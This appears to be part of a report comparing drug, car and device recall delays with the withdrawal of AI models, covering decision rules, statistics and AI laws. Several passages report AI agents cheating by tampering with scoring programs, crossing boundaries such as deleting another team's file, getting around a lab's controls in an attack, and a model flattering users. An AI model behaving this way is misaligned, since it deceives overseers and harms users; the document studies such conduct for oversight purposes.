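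When students were alone, 75% left to report the smoke within six minutes. When two actors sat in the room and ignored it, only 10% of students reported it. Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in 38% of them. If each person had been as likely to act as a student alone, the figure would have been 98%, because all three would have stayed put in only about one group in 64.

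Afterwards, students who had stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam or something from the air conditioning. They had seen the others' calm faces and decided that it wasn't dangerous. The smoke was harmless, but they had no way of knowing that. Something similar could happen in a chat channel where 30 engineers see a strange log entry and each takes the others' silence as a sign that it is normal.

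People in groups do sometimes act. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues published a study of security camera footage of 219 public fights and arguments in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present. The difference may be that anyone can recognise a fight, while smoke from a vent could be several things. Early evidence about an AI model is usually more like the smoke. Unlike Latané and Darley's students, labs can make a named person responsible for finding out what an alert means. That isn't enough by itself, since OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert before the Hugging Face attack and still let the test go on.

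### Persisting with a decision that is failing

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested what people do when bad news concerns their own choice. Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive with research money to invest. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, and the other half were told that a predecessor had chosen. All the students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly over the following years, and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it.

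Students who had picked a division that then failed gave it about $13 million. The other three groups, whose division had done well or who had not picked it themselves, each gave between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw explained the larger sum as an attempt to justify the first decision.

Differences in preference can't explain the gap of nearly $4 million when the division failed. The choosers had picked the division they believed in, while many of those who inherited a choice would have preferred the other one. But the same difference existed when the division succeeded, and there it changed the investment by less than $1 million.

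Later tests have had mixed results. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues reported in 1993 that they found no such bias in seven comparisons with 365 participants, including direct repeats of an earlier study. But Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research in 2012 and found that, on average, people are more likely to persist when they were responsible for the first decision.

The best evidence from real companies comes from banks. A 1997 study by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that they recognised more of their bad loans after senior managers had left, so losses stayed hidden for longer while the people who had approved the loans were in charge. This doesn't prove that the old managers were deceiving themselves, because new managers have a selfish reason to recognise losses they can blame on their predecessors.

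An executive who launched a model is in a similar position when the first bad test results arrive. Persisting is easier for the executive, because a lab can keep a model online by doing nothing, while Staw's students had to spend more money to stand by their choice. A lab could easily check for this bias by giving the same evidence to a manager who had no part in the launch and comparing their conclusions.

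## Statistics on how long recalls and drug withdrawals take

Merck took four years to withdraw Vioxx after a trial first showed extra heart attacks, an ordinary delay among drugs that are eventually withdrawn. To measure typical delays, several groups of researchers have collected hundreds or thousands of withdrawals, investigations and recalls. Their samples include warnings that companies handled well and, in some studies, warnings that led to no recall or withdrawal.

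### From the first report of harm to withdrawal

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every prescription medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn because of side effects. They found 462, with withdrawal dates from 1953 to 2013, and searched the medical literature for the first report of each side effect. The table gives the median delays in years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets. (Medians don't add up the way averages do.)

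| | All 462 drugs | 286 drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the side effect | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The newer drugs look better partly because the list ends in 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 can appear in it only if it was withdrawn within eight years. Side effects did come to light faster over the decades, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that the time between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960.

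Some of the six-year delay may be justified, because the first report is often one doctor's description of a few patients, and nobody should withdraw a useful drug over that alone. Waiting makes sense if someone uses the time to get better evidence, but in most cases nobody did. The best evidence when the drug was withdrawn was still case reports or something similar in 71% of cases, and it was a randomised trial or a systematic review in only 7%. The share of withdrawals based on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs.

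These delays start from the first published report. If a company had internal evidence earlier, as DuPont did with C8, its delay would be longer when counted from that evidence.

Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in only one country. In those 179 cases, either that country overreacted or all the others left a dangerous drug on sale. The paper recommends that regulators and companies start formal studies sooner and consider temporary suspensions or restrictions.

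### How often a warning leads to action

That sample includes only drugs that were withdrawn, so it contains no acknowledged false alarms. More useful here are the FDA's safety signals, which are suspected links between a drug and a harm that FDA staff have noticed in reports from doctors, patients and companies. For example, the FDA's list for April to June 2022 includes a possible drug interaction involving everolimus and sirolimus. In February 2023, the agency was still evaluating whether it needed to act.

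*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) tracks all 603 drug safety signals that the FDA posted from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them. It acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label, and took no action on the other 91. The remaining 190 signals were unresolved, so the share of all 603 that eventually leads to action could be anywhere from 53% to 85%.

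The 78% figure does not measure how many of the signals were real dangers. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and posted a median of only 48 signals a year, so its staff had already discarded most of the weak evidence. A label change is also a small step, which the FDA can reasonably take for a danger that later turns out not to exist. Companies may not resist, because, as Prescrire's *Safety signals* points out, merely mentioning a side effect in a drug's leaflet gives the company ample protection against lawsuits in Europe. When the FDA took no action, the danger may still have been real, but the agency may have lacked the evidence to confirm it.

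Dhodapkar and colleagues found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, but at least one study supported the FDA's decision in only 17 cases. Evaluations of four signals in Sentinel, the FDA's own system for checking suspicions against health records and insurance claims, supported none of the decisions. The FDA may have had evidence it didn't publish, or it may have acted on weak signals. Weak signals are common because, as the editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* notes, a statistical signal reflects the way people report as much as the drug itself. A newspaper story about a side effect can produce a burst of reports even if the drug hasn't changed, and a story about a chatbot could do the same.

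For cars, *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) covers 577 investigations that the American road safety regulator closed between 2009 and 2021. Of these, 268 (46%) led to no recall. That share probably overstates the rate of false alarms, because some of the investigations were audits of earlier recalls, and the regulator sometimes closes a preliminary investigation to open a more thorough one.

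Both figures describe warnings that a regulator had already decided to take seriously. An AI lab has to sort through raw internal warnings, most of which are presumably weaker, and nobody has a comparable figure for those inside any company.

### What speeds up or slows down a recall

The company usually has more evidence than the regulator. When the regulator opened an investigation into a car, it had received 44 complaints on average and the manufacturer had received 222. The median investigation began 567 days after the first complaint to the regulator and took another 212 days. In 290 of the 577 investigations, the manufacturer began a recall before the investigation closed.

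Damavandi and Astvansh report that recalls linked to these investigations came an average of 579 days after the manufacturer became aware of the defect. The figure is rough, since their summary table and text disagree on another average, and defects that attract an investigation may take longer than most to be recalled. Still, it is far longer than the 13 days GM reported, which counted only from when a case entered its formal process.

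A 2017 study of car recalls found that companies acted more slowly on the most serious defects, according to the University of South Carolina. Jayachandran, who co-wrote the study, speculated that internal communication gets worse because nobody wants to admit to a serious problem. This fits the experiments in which people held back bad news when it mattered most. A more innocent explanation is that serious faults can be harder to diagnose and fix. *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry* (Ni and Huang, 2018) treats recall timing as a problem-solving task in which carmakers have to balance competing goals.

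The share of women on a company's board also seems to affect how quickly it recalls products. Wowak, Ball, Post and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, studied 4,271 recalls by 92 American makers of medical products from 2002 to 2013. They measured the days from when a company first learned of a defect to when it began the recall. For the most dangerous defects, an increase of one standard deviation in women's share of board seats went with a recall 16 days faster, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*. Companies with more women on their boards also made about 30% more recalls for minor defects. The University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women were 28 days (35%) faster than all-male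 boards, which implies about 52 days instead of 80.

The comparison within companies rules out the explanation that some firms always have more women and faster recalls. A company that becomes more careful for other reasons might also appoint more women, and the comparison can't fully rule that out, although the researchers tested for it in several ways. The effect on serious recalls seemed to require at least two women, perhaps because a lone dissenter struggles to change a risky decision.

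*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, by Mukherjee, Ball, Darby and Ketchen, covered 2,144 medical device recalls by 50 companies. Companies recalled more slowly when the chief executive owned more of the stock, especially if the defect was severe. Mukherjee told the University of Illinois that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares the chief executive owned was associated with a delay of 26 days. The obvious explanation is that executives with large stakes lose the most when a recall lowers the share price. Boards often give executives shares to align their interests with those of investors, but this can discourage prompt recalls when investors would also prefer not to hear about a defect.

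*Before It's Too Late* used a mathematical model to determine when a company that cares only about profit would be tempted to delay a recall, and found supporting evidence in data on cars. Delay is more tempting when the company notices the defect early, when publicity about a recall would hurt sales badly, and when the product's profit margin is high relative to the cost of recalling it. A company tempted to delay also investigates less, and even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall. A new flagship AI model fits the first two conditions well, since most of its sales are still to come and a public withdrawal would be widely reported.

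### Waiting for a rival, and what share prices measure

Carmakers may also wait for a competitor to issue a recall first. *Hiding in the Herd* analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years with a statistical model in which each recall can temporarily raise the chance of another. It placed 73% of recalls in clusters. On average, a cluster lasted 34 days and consisted of a leading recall followed by 7.6 others. The leader's share price fell by up to 67% more than the followers' did. The advantage of following faded with time, and the penalty for leading grew with the time since the last cluster, so a carmaker that had just missed one cluster had a reason to wait for the next.

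The clusters are only moderate evidence that automakers delay recalls. If the recalls in the sample were spread evenly, there would be one about every 5.6 days, whereas within a cluster there is one about every 4.5 days. This comparison is rough because recalls were more common in some years than others. A rival's recall can also prompt a company to check its own cars for the same fault, particularly if they share a supplier. Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, allows that companies may be doing this unconsciously. AI labs' disclosures have also clustered, with Anthropic and Meta disclosing their models' break-ins soon after OpenAI did. They may have been waiting for cover, or they may have started looking only then.

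Share-price studies compare a company's stock after an announcement with how it would be expected to move given the wider market. Two of these studies differ on whether delaying a recall helps, but they measured different things. One looked at the order in which carmakers issued recalls, and found that waiting for a rival to go first reduced the loss in share price. The other looked at how long medical device makers waited after learning of a defect, and found that an extra three weeks nearly doubled the average loss, with the effect concentrated in severe defects. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) found both benefits and harms from delay in American car recalls from 2010 to 2015. Recalling after competitors helped, with diminishing returns, but recalling first had advantages for sales, and taking a long time to provide a remedy hurt.

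Mukherjee hopes the device results will persuade chief executives that waiting doesn't work. The results may not persuade them, because the study includes only delays that ended in a recall. It leaves out companies that waited and never had to recall the product, for whom waiting worked. Slow recalls may also involve worse defects, which would hurt the share price however quickly the company acted.

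A fall in the share price reflects what investors expect the company to lose through repairs, lawsuits and lost sales, not how much harm the product has done. Merck's shares plunged on the day it stopped selling Vioxx, when the drug stopped harming new patients. Investors also have little reason to care about injuries that nobody can trace to the company.

### What comparable figures exist for AI

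*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which examined 36 public incidents involving AI systems, provides the nearest AI figure on delay. The median time to detect the fault was 72 hours. In 19 incidents, no alert went off, and people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Faults in the evaluations themselves took the longest to detect, with a median of 30 days, and none of the five set off an alert. The sample is small, and incidents that become public may be unusual. More importantly, the AI figure measures only the time to detect a fault, whereas the drug and device figures measure the time from a warning to a withdrawal or recall.

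Incident databases are much larger but record less about each case. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). These counts depend heavily on how each database defines and collects incidents. The paper also warns that people underreport AI harms so heavily that even a database with some double counting probably undercounts them.

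To tell from incident counts whether a system is becoming more dangerous, you also need to know how much people use it. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) measures use by miles driven, which California publishes. For deepfake software, it has to estimate use from how many people have bookmarked the code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Chatbot makers know exactly how many conversations they host and could publish that number, which would be a better measure of use than either. The paper also has to correct for reporting delays, because databases usually log incidents by the date they were reported, days to months after they happened.

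None of this shows when the company first knew of the problem. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which drew on 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, lists fields such as the time of the event, the developer, the consequences and the response, but not the date the developer first had evidence of the problem. *The Recall Decision Exposed* gives that date for 2,120 American car recalls, along with the date of each decision to recall. Nobody seems to have published equivalent dates for AI models, or a count of the internal warnings that labs investigated and dismissed.

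AI companies could easily collect these dates, because they already record them for breakdowns. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a production service that timed each incident from its start to its detection, diagnosis and mitigation. For safety problems, outsiders have to reconstruct the timings from individual cases, and the length of the delay depends on which event they count from. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack nine days after the worst of it began, but about seven weeks after its staff first noticed agents misbehaving.

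### How far the comparison holds

A lab can replace a hosted model within about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this shortens only the last step of a withdrawal. Merck withdrew Vioxx a week after the second trial's warning, so it spent almost all of its four-year delay deciding whether to act.

Models also reach people faster than drugs do. The flattering version of GPT-4o had a huge audience within days, which increased the possible harm but also exposed the fault quickly. If a model harms people slowly, though, the lab may retire it before anyone notices, and may already have trained its successors in the same way. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for less than two years, while the median time to a first report of the side effect was four years for the newer drugs in Onakpoya and colleagues' sample.

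Some harms from chatbots may never enter any database. Prescriptions and, usually, medical records show who took a drug, so a researcher can go back years later and compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. Someone who quits a job or stops taking a medicine because a chatbot encouraged it may tell nobody, and may not blame the chatbot. The conversation might be the only evidence, and the user can delete it.

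## Decision rules for restricting or withdrawing a model

Recall statistics show how long companies waited to act, but not whether the delay was justified. To decide how long to wait, a lab needs a decision rule, which states in advance what it will do in response to particular evidence. The simplest rule compares the harm a model may be doing with what people would lose without it.

### The expected-harm rule

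Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm the model does each day if it is, and *C* the daily loss from withdrawing the model, which is the same whether or not the danger is real. If the lab leaves the model online, the expected harm is *p* × *H* a day. So the lab should withdraw the model when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

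Suppose a lab updates its chatbot, and a week later staff find several answers that recommend dangerously high doses of common medicines. They can't tell whether these are isolated errors or the result of a fault in the update. They estimate that a real fault would do $10 million of harm a day, equivalent to roughly one death a day at the value the US Department of Transportation put on a life in 2015. Withdrawing the chatbot would cost its users and the lab $2 million a day, so the threshold for withdrawal is a 20% chance (2/10) that the fault is real. If staff put the chance at 30%, the expected harm is $3 million a day and the lab should withdraw the chatbot, even though the evidence is probably a false alarm.

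If a lab withdraws a model when the expected harm from keeping it deployed exceeds the loss from withdrawing it, a 50% threshold is right only when the harm would be exactly twice that loss. Many people nonetheless feel that a company should act only once a danger is more likely than not.

The answer also depends on whose losses the lab counts. If most victims never find out what hurt them, the lab might expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm. A lab that counted only its own losses would then set *H* at $1 million. If it also bore the whole $2 million cost of withdrawal, it would not withdraw the chatbot even if it were certain of the fault. Ford's memo on rollover fires used similar arithmetic, and its result depended on using a low value for a life.

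### Adding a restriction

A lab can usually do something milder than withdraw the model. In this case, it could block medical questions. Some users would get around the block or mention a medicine in passing, so we assume that it would remove 80% of the harm. We also assume that it would cost $0.4 million a day.

| | Expected daily cost | If *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot alone | $10 million × *p* | $3.0 million |
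| Block medical questions | $0.4 million + $2 million × *p* | $1.0 million |
| Withdraw the chatbot | $2 million | $2.0 million |

Blocking is now the best choice, because it beats doing nothing once *p* passes 5%, and withdrawal beats blocking only once *p* passes 80%. When a good restriction is available, the lab should act on much weaker evidence than it would without one, but should require much stronger evidence before withdrawing the whole product.

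This depends heavily on how well the restriction works. If the block removed only half of the harm, withdrawal would be better at any probability above 32%, and the choice at 30% would be very close. Labs have a reason to be optimistic about their filters, so they should measure the share of harm removed before they rely on it.

### When to wait for a better test

Managers who doubt a warning often ask for more evidence. That can be sensible, but the lab still has to decide what to do with the model in the meantime. Suppose a test that would settle the question takes five days, and the lab plans to replace the chatbot in 30 days anyway. If the test finds a fault, the lab will withdraw the chatbot for the remaining 25 days, at a cost of $50 million. There is a 30% chance of this, so the expected cost after the test is $15 million. The cost of the five days before it depends on what the lab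 does with the chatbot:

| | During the test | After the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot alone | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| Withdraw it | $10 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| Block medical questions | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |

Blocking medical questions for all 30 days without running the test would also cost $30 million. The test is therefore worth $10 million to a lab that keeps the block in place while it waits, but nothing to a lab that leaves the chatbot unrestricted. Boeing made the second choice when it left the 737 MAX flying while it worked on a fix.

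Most tests are less reliable than this. Suppose the test catches 90% of real faults but also fails 20% of sound models. If the probability of a fault starts at 30%, a failed test raises it to 66% and a passed test lowers it to 5.1%. Both figures lie between 5% and 80%, so the lab should block medical questions whatever the result, and gains nothing by waiting for it. A manager who wants another test should be able to name a result that would change the decision.

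### Checking every day without multiplying false alarms

Evidence about a deployed model usually arrives a little at a time, and testing it repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A standard significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that repeating the test as data accumulate, and stopping at the first significant result, raises that chance to about 14% after five tests and 25% after twenty. A lab that tested this way every day would eventually get a false alarm about a harmless model.

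Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, had solved this problem during the Second World War while working on the inspection of military supplies. In his sequential test, an inspector calculates after each batch how many times more probable the results so far are if the danger is real than if it is not. The inspector stops and treats the danger as real if this ratio rises above an upper limit, stops and treats the product as sound if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps checking. Limits of 18 (0.90/0.05) and roughly 0.105 (0.10/0.95) hold false alarms to about 5% and missed dangers to about 10%, even when the inspector checks the results after every batch.

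In the chatbot example, doctors could grade 1,000 answers a day from an unrestricted copy that no patient can reach. A sound model would give an average of two dangerous answers a day, and a faulty one four. With the usual formula for rare events, each dangerous answer doubles the ratio, and each day divides it by about 7.4. If the doctors find five dangerous answers on each of the first two days, the ratio reaches 18.8, above the upper limit. If they find one each day, it falls to about 0.07, below the lower limit. The test would usually take three or four days.

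The lab can also update its original estimate by multiplying the odds that the fault is real by this ratio. A ratio of 18.8 raises the probability from 30% to 89%, so the lab should withdraw the chatbot. A ratio of 0.07 lowers it from 30% to 3%, so the lab should lift the block.

Vaccine researchers use a version of this test that doesn't require guessing the size of the danger in advance. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American project that pools medical records from several health organisations, applies it every week. By early 2008 the project had detected extra fever-related seizures in toddlers who received one combined injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox instead of two separate ones. The government's vaccine advisers stopped preferring the combined injection, but doctors could still use it. During the first six months of Covid vaccination, the project monitored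 23 serious conditions over nearly 12 million doses of the mRNA vaccines, and the test flagged none of them.

These researchers know from years of records how often toddlers have seizures anyway. A lab may have no such baseline rate for a new kind of misbehaviour and would first have to measure one on earlier models. It also has to allow for the number of dangers it monitors. If it runs 100 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about five false alarms from a safe model.

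### Harm that nobody can undo

A lab can reverse a withdrawal the next day, unlike any deaths the model causes. Suppose, with the other figures unchanged, that the danger is instead that the model helps criminals hack into power grids. If that danger is real, it adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of an attack that does $50 billion of damage, which raises *H* by $50 million a day to $60 million. At a probability of 30%, blocking hacking requests with the same 80% success now has an expected cost of $4 million a day, against $2 million for withdrawal. The lab should withdraw the model at any probability above about 13%.

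Even if the danger is real, there is a 97% chance that no such attack will happen in the first month. Withdrawing the model will therefore nearly always seem to have been an overreaction, and the lab's managers would wrongly learn from experience that they can ignore such warnings.

Another reason to be careful with irreversible choices is that better information may be coming. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when it is, giving up some benefit to keep one's options open is worthwhile. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Withdrawing a hosted model is mostly reversible, though some customers may not come back and some may come to harm without it.

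If the potential damage is large enough, even a tiny probability of disaster can justify almost any action. If an attack would do $5 trillion of damage, the lab should withdraw the model at a probability of about 0.2%, but nobody can reliably tell 0.2% from 0.02%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies this difficulty as the main weakness of relying on risk estimates, because AI has few past accidents to learn from and rare disasters are especially hard to estimate.

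Climate planners face a similar problem and often test each option against many possible futures instead of a single forecast. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists this method as a candidate for AI, where it is largely untested. In the medical example, suppose staff still put *p* at 30%, but their estimate of *H* could be ten times too high or too low. The table gives the expected daily loss for each option.

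| | *H* is $1 million | *H* is $10 million | *H* is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot alone | $0.3 million | $3.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Block medical questions | $0.46 million | $1.0 million | $6.4 million |
| Withdraw the chatbot | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

Each option is best in one column, but some mistakes cost much more than others. Compared with the best choice, withdrawing the chatbot loses at most $1.7 million a day, blocking loses at most $4.4 million a day, and leaving the chatbot alone loses up to $28 million a day. When a lab has little idea how bad a danger is, caution has the smaller worst-case loss, although this result depends on how extreme a future the lab is willing to consider.

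### Withdraw unless the lab can show the model is safe

Some people would skip the arithmetic and have the lab withdraw the model on credible evidence of a serious danger, until it can show that the model is safe. The best argument for this rule is that it gives the lab a strong reason to investigate quickly. Otherwise the lab gains from leaving the question open, because it controls the tests and earns money every day the model stays online. Under such a rule, Merck would probably have run a trial of heart risk in 2000 instead of getting the answer by accident in 2004.

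The rule fails if "credible evidence" means any evidence at all. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using. The table gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios.

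| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the best of the 20 models cheated sometimes, so a lab that withdrew every model caught cheating would have none left to offer. Britain's AI Security Institute also caught all five leading models it tested taking banned shortcuts in hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute treats the cheating rates it measured as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

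A threshold of, say, 5% would be better but still awkward. Faisal's margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't show whether that model is above or below the threshold. A cheating rate also doesn't measure harm. A model that cheats in 0.8% of ten million daily tasks cheats 80,000 times a day, while one that cheats in 62.8% of 100,000 daily tasks cheats 62,800 times.

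A more workable rule would count evidence as credible when it contradicts something the lab relied on when it decided to release the model. A 4% cheating rate that the lab measured and accepted before launch would not require withdrawal, but a jump to 40% after an update would. The lab would also need a definition of "safe" that it could meet, since no test can rule out every danger.

### Responding in proportion

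Regulators in several dangerous industries combine fixed limits with a more flexible rule for the risks between them. In Britain's nuclear industry, each plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues describe a common rule for the range between two such limits. The operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", paying for further safety measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

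This gives more weight to safety. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, the lab in the medical example would withdraw its chatbot when 3 × *p* × *H* exceeded *C*. If the lab had no way to restrict the chatbot instead, its threshold for *p* would fall from 20% to about 7%. Critics say the principle is vague and discourages innovation.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scale for AI, in which the company sets its responses to each category of expected harm in advance. A scale like this keeps users from losing a whole product over a fault in one part. It may also make staff more willing to report problems, because a report won't always lead to drastic action.

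A company can make almost any response look proportionate by playing down the danger. GM labelled a fault in its cars an inconvenience, which made telling customers to lighten their key rings look proportionate. A lab can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would show that a mild response has failed and which stronger one will replace it.

### Counting only the risk a model adds

If a lab withdraws a model and its users move to an equally dangerous rival, the public loses a product without becoming safer. Some companies therefore count only marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what would happen without it. Up to a point, this applies the expected-harm rule correctly, because *H* should be the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If half of the chatbot's bad medical answers would have come from a rival anyway, *H* falls to $5 million a day, and the threshold in the simplest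 version of the example rises from 20% to 40%. Anthropic reasoned this way about Fable 5 when it found that weaker models could do the same things.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks allowed for some comparison with competitors' models. OpenAI's framework let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and acknowledge the change publicly.

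The argument is most convincing for misuse by a determined attacker, who needs only one unprotected model. It is much weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as damage to mental health, because many users of a withdrawn model won't switch to a rival. Attackers may also do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. And a lab rarely knows enough about a rival's model to compare it with its own. In 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed one of the company's thresholds.

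Counting only the risk each developer adds can also leave no one responsible for most of the danger. A reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the idea, gives an example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The total chance of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points. The three contributions total under nine points, which leaves about 90% of the risk unaccounted for.

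Small increases also add up. If a rule allows each new model to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk could be about 2.7 times as high after 20 releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the riskiest models now available. Only the first type shows the cumulative increase, because its baseline stays fixed.

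A comparison with rivals is fairest when people have already downloaded the rival model's weights, because nobody can then withdraw it. If the rival model is hosted, its maker could withdraw it, so the lab should warn that company and the authorities before using the rival model as an excuse.

### Who supplies the numbers

All of these rules depend on estimates that usually come from the company with the most to lose. In the simplest version of the medical example, the lab must withdraw its chatbot if it estimates the probability at 30% but not at 19%, and an outsider could not easily prove that the 19% estimate was wrong.

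Labs can fix the thresholds in advance. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they know how large it is, and that a limit set beforehand makes this harder. They concede that a preset limit also gives companies a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. Their remedies include having regulators check the estimates, using outside assessors, and splitting an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it.

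If the final estimate is the product of five numbers, one person can halve it by trimming each number by 13%, which nobody would notice. Splitting the work among five assessors who never see each other's figures would make this much harder to arrange.

Experienced regulators disagree widely about where to set risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In 2024 they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which labs can test more reliably, and letting risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them.

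Later work has tried to make the estimates reliable enough to count for more in decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives six steps for quantifying a risk and applies them to AI-assisted hacking. But in April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that labs still relied mainly on capability thresholds, often without a safety margin for tests that underestimate a model. Capability thresholds are also little help with a chatbot that flatters its users or gets doses wrong.

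A rule written in advance can be wrong for a case nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was. But a rule hardly binds a lab that can depart from it whenever it likes. A reasonable compromise is to have a temporary restriction start automatically when a threshold is crossed, and to let the lab lift it only after recording what new evidence changed its estimate. In the medical example, five days of needless blocking would cost $2 million, while leaving a real fault in place for five days would do $50 million of harm.

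## What AI laws and the labs' own policies require after deployment

No AI law now in force sets a probability of harm above which a lab must restrict or withdraw a model. The two main American state laws require companies to report certain events and to follow safety policies they write themselves. The European Union's law goes further by letting the European Commission press a company to take a model off the market.

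| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same events as in California | A "serious incident" |
| Knowledge required | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred | Knowing, or reasonably suspecting, that the model was involved |
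| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services (for the 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
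| Power to demand withdrawal | No | No | Yes |

### California's list of incidents

SB 53 covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The reporting deadlines, which Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, sets out, run from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident. The statute counts four kinds of event:

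- Somebody gets at a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk does actual harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

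(Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* summarises the list a little more broadly, adding major property damage from a loss of control.)

Only the last kind can occur before anyone is hurt, so it is the only one that internal evidence alone can trigger. The list doesn't include a test result showing that a model can help make a biological weapon.

Even the Hugging Face attack may not qualify. No injuries have been reported, and the attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but the company could argue that the agents didn't deceive it, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

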